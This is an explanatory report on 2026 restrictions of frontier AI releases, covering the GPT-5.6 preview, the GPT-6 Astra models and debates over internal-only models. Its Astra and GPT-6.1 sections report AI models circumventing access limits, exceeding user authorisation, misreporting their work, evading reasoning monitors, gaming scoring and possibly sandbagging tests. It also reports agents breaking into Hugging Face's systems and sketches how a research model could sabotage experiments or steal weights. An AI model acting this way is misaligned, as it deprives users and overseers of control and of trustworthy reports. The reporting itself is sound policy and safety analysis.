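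How the government judged the risk remains unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on an evaluation of the model's risks and pointed to Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards used before the order and those used after it, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, either the government's fears had a source other than CAISI or it thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough.

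### GPT-5.6 opens to approved customers

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with officials since before the Fable order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to start with a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

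OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. The partners could use all three versions of GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's API and its programming tool, Codex. The versions are called Sol, Terra and Luna, from strongest to weakest. AlgeriaTech puts the number of partners at roughly 20, a figure not in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent names to the government and got feedback on them.

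Officials and reporters described the approval differently. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted its restrictions, and Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* cites Axios' reporting that Commerce had approved the wider release after more tests. But a White House official told Axios that there had been no "green light", because OpenAI needed no permission. The wording mattered because Trump's June order had disclaimed any preclearance requirement. Still, according to Axios' source, Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

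| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| What it used | A written order under export law | A request from two White House offices |
| Who could use the model | No customers at first, then selected American organisations (Mythos 5 only) | A small group whose names OpenAI had shared with officials |
| Open to the public | 1 July, after about 18 days offline | 9 July, after a preview of 13 days |

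OpenAI's own safety policy did not require the limit. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol found flaws in the Firefox and Chromium browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete attack by itself. Sol therefore stayed below the policy's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI gave uncertainty about such tests as one reason for a phased release. It objected to government approval of customers as a long-term default, because this kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others, but it accepted the limit as the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

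The request probably did little harm to OpenAI. Roytburg and Nolan report that people would spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the public launch, and the preview lasted about that long. But OpenAI may have scheduled that work only after it knew about the delay.

### The case for treating a model as a strategic asset

The fullest argument for this kind of control predates both models. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A government can deter a rival state by threatening to retaliate, but a terrorist group may have nothing to lose. The paper therefore recommends nonproliferation, which means keeping the capability away from such groups by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into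 the models that companies offer. According to the paper, even China and the United States have a common interest in this. Wang has since moved to Meta, where his laboratory publishes weights that people in any country can download.

Aschenbrenner was more concerned with China. In "Situational Awareness" (2024), he argued that American laboratories protected their secrets so badly that they were in effect giving them to the Chinese government. If AI is about to speed up its own development, a spy who copies the weights or the key training methods at the right moment could eliminate the American lead and the time he hoped the leader would spend on safety. He wanted the laboratories to adopt the kind of security governments use for military secrets.

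Together, these arguments make a strong case for some public control over releases. A model that can attack power companies and banks is useful to a hostile group even if the group never obtains the weights, and nobody can promise that its safeguards will hold. The company earns the revenue from an early launch, but other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Officials may also know things about foreign hackers that the company doesn't. A delay of a few weeks is worth accepting if it prevents one serious attack, and defenders can use the time to fix vulnerabilities. The government also has its own uses for these models. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA for offensive cyber operations. A state that uses a model for attacks has a reason to keep its targets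 from using that model.

The GPT-5.6 preview fits this case better than the Fable order does. Officials acted before the launch, because of what the model could do, and looked at who would use it. Aschenbrenner's argument in particular gives little support to the Fable order, because he was worried about theft of the weights, which shutting out paying customers does not prevent.

### Sacks and the case for fast release

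Sacks also argued from the race, but for the opposite policy. After the White House's request to OpenAI, he wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to call AI a global race and to say that "the way to win it was to be pro-innovation". He warned that the country would depart from that strategy at its peril, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

His view assumes that the United States wins the race if the world runs on American technology, as Sacks has held. On that view, a model that foreigners can't use doesn't help the United States win, and every week of delay gives Chinese companies a chance to sign up its customers. Axios noted that use of open Chinese models had surged in the weeks before, partly because they were cheap. If the goal were instead to build superintelligence before any other country, the United States could keep its models secret and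 still win.

Two weeks earlier, Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic as a reluctant last resort. That is consistent with his objection to the two-week preview if he saw the order as an emergency fix for one product and the preview as the start of a general rule. Still, a ban on all foreign users harms the spread of American technology more than a two-week preview does.

How much a delay helps China depends on whether it also slows research. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it mostly doesn't, because the laboratories keep training at the same pace. He estimated that American models were about nine months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American release waited two months, the lead in models people can buy would drop to seven months and stay there. He was more worried about much longer delays.

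The estimate doesn't account for how delays affect funding. Companies pay for new data centres partly from sales and partly with investors' money, and one venture capitalist told Axios that government-controlled delays were "hugely bearish" for the industry. If delays cut investment, they slow research after all. Delays also matter more if the lead is smaller. Axios cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up on cybersecurity, which would make the restrictions nearly pointless. But AISI's tests the following month put the best open models four to seven months behind.

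### Allies, favourites and concentrated power

Foreign governments had a different reason to object. The Fable order applied to allies and adversaries alike, without warning, and showed them that Washington could take away a tool their companies used. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that such countries may turn to Chinese models instead. That is a serious risk for a policy meant to preserve American leadership, and it grows with each order. Beijing could also cut off a Chinese company's hosted service, but a country can download open Chinese weights and keep them.

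Other critics worried about favouritism. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, argued that there had been an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules in the country since Mythos, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Without published criteria, a company denied approval can't tell whether officials objected to its model or its politics. Anthropic had grounds for suspicion because the Pentagon had tried to brand it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, during a dispute over military use of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Fable order and said it proved the Pentagon right. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other companies' models with comparable skills.

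The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that officials were acting purely on a vendetta against Anthropic, because they also restricted a company they had good relations with. They still treated the two companies unequally. OpenAI had weeks of discussion and could propose which customers would get access, while Anthropic received an order at the end of a working week. Sacks says Anthropic caused this by refusing to act, but it is hard to tell whether he is right without the government's records.

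In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had held them all to the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Kessler later said that Commerce's export-control letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences.

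Kessler also told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. The law firm HSF Kramer had already asked in *License to Model* (2026) how voluntary the review could be after what had happened to Anthropic. Kessler's statement makes the review less voluntary than Trump's order describes.

The Stimson Center objects more broadly that access limits put control of AI in the hands of a few companies and agencies. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* goes further, warning that a government able to hold up a model's release could demand that the model describe the world in a way the government likes. The known dispute was about hacking, and nothing made public about either case suggests such a demand, though a secret approval process would make one hard to detect.

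Stimson also thinks officials were neglecting better defences. Even as the administration limited these models, it proposed cutting $700 million from the agency that helps protect civilian networks.

### Why a state race may defeat itself

"The Manhattan Trap" (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. The paper assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments believe this. A rival that expects permanent defeat then has a strong reason to sabotage the leading project, or even go to war, before the leader finishes. Both sides also hurry, which makes both more likely to lose control of what they build. If one government does win, the few people who command its system could overpower the courts, the legislature and the voters. All three dangers grow with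 the size of the expected military advantage.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back and races only because it fears that the other will. Reliable inspection could then be enough to stop the race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Goldstein doubts that China would join the coordinated slowdown Anthropic has called for, and Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

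Katzke and Futerman were writing about a national project to build superintelligence, which is a far bigger step than restricting access for a few weeks. Limits on release could even help build trust between Washington and Beijing. Mowshowitz suggested that Washington had just shown it would give up something valuable for security, and should use this to open talks with Beijing. The Fable order was badly designed for that purpose because it rested partly on the fear that China's intelligence services would get the model. Beijing could easily have read it as another move in the race.

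### The search for a regular process

By July almost everyone involved wanted a more orderly process. In June, days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models after outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process". Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up its work on a more systematic approach, with CAISI and the NSA setting and monitoring the standards. Classified tests would make it harder for companies to train their models to pass, but a company might not know that its model had failed until officials told it.

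On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. A signatory can still release a model over the government's objections, and the Commerce Department can still respond with another private letter.

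## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra series, August–November 2026: split access, a cancelled release and a new one

Two months after it opened GPT-5.6 to the public, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the highest danger level in its own safety policy. It made Astra available to paying customers but limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay reliably enough within what users had authorised, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The White House had asked for the limits on GPT-5.6, but OpenAI presented the three Astra decisions as its own.

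### OpenAI's procedure for dangerous models

OpenAI published its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that it tracks an ability if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Three kinds of ability qualified: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (skill at the research that produces better AI). OpenAI moved persuasion to other policies. It was still working out how to measure some further risks, such as a model copying itself or deliberately doing badly in tests.

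Each tracked category has two thresholds:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known threat | Helps an expert create a new one |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
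| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Automates AI research fully, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, when only its own staff and systems use the model. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview, by contrast, applied only to customers.

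Neither level forbids a release. OpenAI tests what the model can do and collects evidence about the safeguards in an internal report. A Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains only a summary of that report because the full version might help attackers. Whether a model goes on sale depends on whether its safeguards are judged sufficient, but outsiders have less evidence about this than about the model's rating, which they can compare with published test results.

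The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

The argument for the clause is that a model adds little risk when criminals can already get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. The argument against it is that the least careful developer sets the standard, and everyone else only has to do slightly better. If all developers followed the clause, none of them could be the first to lower its safeguards, but a single developer that doesn't follow it is enough to start a decline in safeguards.

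OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards met the ordinary standard, and did not use the clause to justify the release. Competition could still have influenced the decision, because a company in a hurry may find it easier to conclude that its safeguards are sufficient.

### From special models to special permissions

In April 2026 OpenAI offered vetted users two specialised models, GPT-5.4-Cyber for security work and GPT-Rosalind for the life sciences. By September it was also giving vetted users its main models with fewer refusals.

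The security programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak access. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and apply. Daybreak Blue, the level for defenders, allows work that the ordinary version of Astra mostly refuses. OpenAI found that Astra normally completed 2.4 percent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a flaw by attacking it, but completed 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses, the rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Daybreak Blue users still got full help with only 3.5 percent of a broader set of requests, many of which went beyond the programme's purpose.

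A separate programme gives vetted organisations more help with biology that could also serve weapons research. OpenAI still monitors users of both programmes and blocks the most dangerous requests from all users.

Daybreak could reach far more defenders than Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 organisations. A security specialist at a small firm can apply, even if the firm doesn't make any of the world's most important software. But a larger programme is harder to police, and each approved account is worth stealing. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, and is limiting access for high-risk organisations and countries.

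### How Astra came to be rated Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not one of them, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring.

In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused any work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, including restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

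Some of the evidence was weaker than it looked. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But it may have learned about some of those flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the testers had given it, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore made a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws.

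OpenAI's experts also told Astra to attack a browser and the core of an operating system. They watched for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

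Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

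OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra was only High, since the Critical definition requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems". It chose Critical, which carries stricter duties. This is some evidence that OpenAI took the framework seriously, although calling a product the first of its kind to reach Critical also advertises its capability.

### Selling a model rated Critical

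OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got it first and that other paying customers would follow, except those on the cheapest plan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company was offering it to businesses a week later through ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and its API. Most of the limits on who could use Astra therefore lasted only days, and the rest depended on price, but OpenAI kept the limits on its help with hacking.

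OpenAI had to guard against two dangers: people using Astra for attacks, and Astra doing harm that nobody had asked for.

OpenAI used several layers of protection against malicious users. It trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier scans conversations for hacking or biology and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which can block the answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the numerical activity inside Astra as it writes and can pause an answer for a closer check.

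In one test with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That refusal rate alone does not protect against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The other layers of safeguards make success less likely, and OpenAI can ban someone who keeps trying. Four outside testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own testers, who could see Astra's reasoning and the internal policies, did find new ways to get help with exploits, and the company took steps against these methods.

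It is harder to tell how well OpenAI dealt with the second danger. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test from very difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting shortcut that required attacking the surrounding test system instead of the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, seriously attempted this in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra in none.

Astra did less well in a test of whether it respected warnings, such as a message denying it access to a file. It looked for a way around the restriction in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The situations were mostly low-stakes.

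OpenAI warned that its shortcut test covered only two planted services and provided little evidence about other situations. For a broader check, OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. Astra overreached only rarely, for example by using privileged access without clear approval or by giving automated programs wider permissions than the task needed. It received about half as many flags for the more serious cases as GPT-5.6 Sol.

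OpenAI's staff don't use Codex the way customers do, so the simulation is only a rough guide to ordinary use. The flags also came from judging Astra's written reasoning, so they could miss misconduct if the model can keep signs of it out of that reasoning.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning and its actions when it uses tools for customers, and can stop a task that seems to exceed the user's instructions. The monitor runs while Astra works instead of approving each step, so some harm can happen before it intervenes. OpenAI was relying more on monitoring even though its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to. The tests did not show that Astra evades monitors on its own initiative.

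### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld for its own conduct

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. Jain also mentioned how the model reported its work to users.

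Both faults concern the model's behaviour towards honest users. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because spammers might misuse it, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because hackers might. Vetting customers helps with that kind of danger, but it does much less about a model that exceeds its instructions, because the model can do so while working for even the most trustworthy bank or hospital. A careful customer may notice the problem sooner, but only if the model reports honestly on its work.

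Jain described a trade-off behind the decision. Users want a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, and OpenAI calls a model that gives up too easily "lazy". GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but a model can also be too persistent. Suppose a user asks a model to update a customer database and the system denies it access. A lazy model stops at once, a good one looks for a permitted route or asks the user, and an overly persistent one finds another employee's password and completes the task. Developers who reward models mainly for finishing tasks may end up with the overly persistent kind.

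Jain gave no test results in the published remarks, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or how it compares with the original Astra. OpenAI kept selling the original even though that model had worked around restrictions in some tests.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. It had just disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of two US government agencies. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* adds that the company also gave an update on incidents in June, when its models had accessed Australian government systems without authorisation. Another incident with a newly released model would have embarrassed OpenAI and could have exposed it to lawsuits. A model that ignores its users' limits is also a poor product, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to withhold it.

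Even so, the decision is better evidence of restraint than most of OpenAI's earlier ones. The company cancelled the release of a finished flagship model a day before its annual developer conference, and the reason it gave reflected badly on its own work. The loss to OpenAI was limited, though, because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and the company did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the new version.

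Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, welcomed the decision but told the BBC that regulators should also check such models independently. Gina Neff, a professor at the University of Cambridge, thought the decision showed how much work OpenAI still had to do on safety.

Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships. It isn't obvious that the bar should be higher for release when the danger is a model exceeding its authority, since such a model inside OpenAI may be working close to the company's training systems and unreleased models. OpenAI did tighten its internal controls. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which it published in November, describes cutting off live internet access during frontier training and monitoring every internal use of its models that involves tools.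 OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the self-improvement threshold

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that only GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for AI self-improvement. It was the first model at that level that OpenAI released to customers.

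OpenAI used five tests of self-improvement. In one, the model has to find bugs in real OpenAI research experiments. These bugs had taken the company's researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra solved 78 percent of them in September, still below the threshold for High. In the other tests, the model speeds up small programs for OpenAI's chips, shortens the training of a small language model, improves an existing model through further training, and competes on practical machine-learning problems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the improvement on the small-model training test a huge jump.

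These are useful research skills, but none of the tests requires a model to run the training of a new frontier model. High is also well below Critical, the level at which AI research would no longer need people. In September, OpenAI had said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

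The self-improvement rating raises a different problem from the cybersecurity rating, because the model may be most dangerous inside OpenAI. The system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes how a model that helps with research could alter test results, create bad training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work might look normal enough to pass human review, then weaken the safety of later models. The model could also obtain passwords or model weights and run without permission. Restricting customers' access does little to prevent either danger. OpenAI said it had strengthened containment for its own training and testing and expanded its monitoring.

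Selling the model widely could also speed up the race, since a model that helps OpenAI's researchers may help its competitors' researchers too. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for this release, but these do less to stop a rival's engineers from using the model for ordinary programming that speeds up their research.

OpenAI also tightened access to hacking help. At launch, only Daybreak Red, a smaller group with separate approval, was to get the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals. The company made both models refuse more high-risk requests after finding that they were less resistant to jailbreaks than before.

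An outside test led to another correction before the launch. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused to help with a task about evading the screening of dangerous genetic material. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers were probably never at risk from this gap, but without the correction the filters would have been the only protection. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, which left only four days before the release to act on anything new in it.

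It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra fixed both of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reported that the new models did about as well as the original Astra on most tests of conduct but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This resembles one of Jain's two complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better on this point or whether the company accepted a fault it had rejected in September.

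Independent evidence on a related fault is more favourable. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat by exploiting gaps in how a task is scored. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 from Musk's company and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If models that cheat more also tend to ignore other limits, some models on general sale behave much worse than the ones OpenAI hesitates to release, and OpenAI's high standard protects only its own customers.

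All such tests are less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz suspects that it noticed some of the biology tests and, deliberately or not, did worse on them than it could have, mainly because the results conflict. The outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements, while OpenAI's own basic biology tests showed a slight decline. Different tests can also disagree for ordinary reasons, so his suspicion is unconfirmed. If a model does behave differently when it notices a test, its good scores for conduct are less reassuring too.

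### What competition explains

OpenAI made large claims for these models while describing their dangers. At the September launch its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that safety had to become the top priority. Such a claim could once have had direct financial consequences, because an exclusivity clause in OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft would have ended when OpenAI reached AGI, but the companies dropped those terms in April. By September the claim was still very valuable to OpenAI, mostly because it impressed customers, investors and new staff.

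People inside OpenAI were uneasy about the race. Three days after the launch, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, Axios reports. OpenAI's conduct that summer partly matched this concern. It delayed parts of Astra's development and held back some larger training runs beyond the first two weeks. It restarted the last of the large runs on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

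By November OpenAI was competing openly on quality and price. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. OpenAI also cut Astra's prices by 20 percent, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A shortage of computing power was probably no longer the main limit on access to Astra, because a company that can't serve its existing customers has little reason to attract more with lower prices. The price cut is also hard to reconcile with concern about acceleration risk.

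Bloomberg (2026) noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own listing until the following year. Releasing a strong new model at that time could take attention from Anthropic and help OpenAI with investors. But the timing is weak evidence that OpenAI hurried, because SecureBio had been testing the model since October, and a company that launches something every few weeks will often do so near a rival's major event.

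OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow its releases, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this claim. Yet only eleven weeks passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and customers could buy a frontier model throughout. Competition probably explains why OpenAI worked so quickly to replace the cancelled model, but not why it withheld it.

OpenAI also lost less business by restricting access because other companies had restrictions of their own. Google restricted first access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September, and offered the hacking skills of a smaller model, Flash Cyber, only to vetted defenders. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each decided to keep their models' strongest hacking configurations from general sale. A customer whom OpenAI turns away therefore can't simply buy the same thing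 from the other two. If a competitor, including a developer of open models, offered similar skills to everyone, OpenAI would lose customers and could use its competitor clause to relax its own limits.

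## Models kept inside the company: Safe Superintelligence and the dispute of late 2026

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. He wanted the company to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence, whereas OpenAI still had another flagship model to sell when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. By late 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep their own strongest models inside the company too, and whether to train such models at all.

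### A laboratory without customers

SSI's founders announced that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They argued that this would leave safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". SSI would have no launch dates to meet or customers to keep, whereas a company that sells AI has to respond to its rivals' launches and needs some people to run its products instead of doing research.

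The plan frees SSI from competition for sales, but a rival can still build superintelligence first, and anyone who thinks the winner gains a lasting advantage will still want to hurry. SSI also answers to investors, who had put in about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 and presumably want a return eventually. The $3 billion is far less than the largest laboratories spend, but Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the gap in computing power for research was smaller than it looked, because SSI's rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers.

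In the same interview, Sutskever said he might change the plan, partly because superintelligence could take a long time and partly because he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually. He thought people find it hard to imagine a system that doesn't exist yet, so the public and governments will take powerful AI seriously only once they can see it. He expected that even a company that went straight for superintelligence would release it in steps.

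Sutskever's second reason weakens the safety case for releasing nothing. A laboratory that works in private for years and then presents a superintelligence gives everyone else very little time to prepare. OpenAI made a similar point about GPT-2 in 2019, when it said researchers needed practice at deciding what was safe to publish. But people can learn from a model even when access to it is restricted. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, changed minds in Washington while only selected partners could use it.

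### What Axios reported

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

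According to the article's headline, the models were too powerful to ever release, but the sources disagreed about that, and some thought researchers could solve the problem. The sources also said that monitoring is difficult in general because more capable models may hide their reasoning or behave differently when they notice a test.

Some of this matches the public record. Mills points to an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and to an unreleased OpenAI model that helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. So the companies do have stronger models than the ones they sell. Some gap is expected because a company needs time to test a model before launching it.

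The claim that nobody can control these models has much less support. The published account names no employee or model and gives no test results. It doesn't specify how many of the sources work at each company, or whether "many employees" means a tenth of the researchers or most of them. Alarmed employees are also more likely to talk to a journalist. The sources may still be right, and employees who could lose their jobs have good reason to stay anonymous. But an outsider can't tell from the article whether a typical internal model is slightly worse behaved than GPT-6.1 Astra or far more dangerous.

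OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model.

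Neither company denied that it had models it was struggling to make safe. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that the Texas congressman Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called the fears a distraction. He said "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, but he thought the prospect of enormous legal liability would restrain the companies. Liability works best after an accident that a court can trace to somebody, and it gives a company little reason to tell outsiders about a near miss inside its own systems.

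### When a model is worth more inside

Safety is one reason to keep a model internal. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, could be another. A company can earn money by selling a model that is good at AI research, but it may improve every model it builds afterwards by using that model in its own research.

This doesn't explain why a company would refuse to sell the model, because it can use the model for research and sell it too. For the explanation to work, selling must make the model less valuable for research, perhaps by taking up chips that researchers need or by giving rivals the same help.

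Suppose a laboratory is three months ahead of its rival and has a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast. If it keeps the model to itself for six months, it does nine months' worth of work while its rival does six, and its lead doubles to six months. If it sells the model and the rival gets the full speed-up too, both do nine months' worth and the lead stays at three months. With a speed-up of only 10 percent, withholding the model would add about 18 days to the lead instead of three months. The incentive to withhold therefore depends on how large the speed-up is and how much of it a rival can get as a customer.

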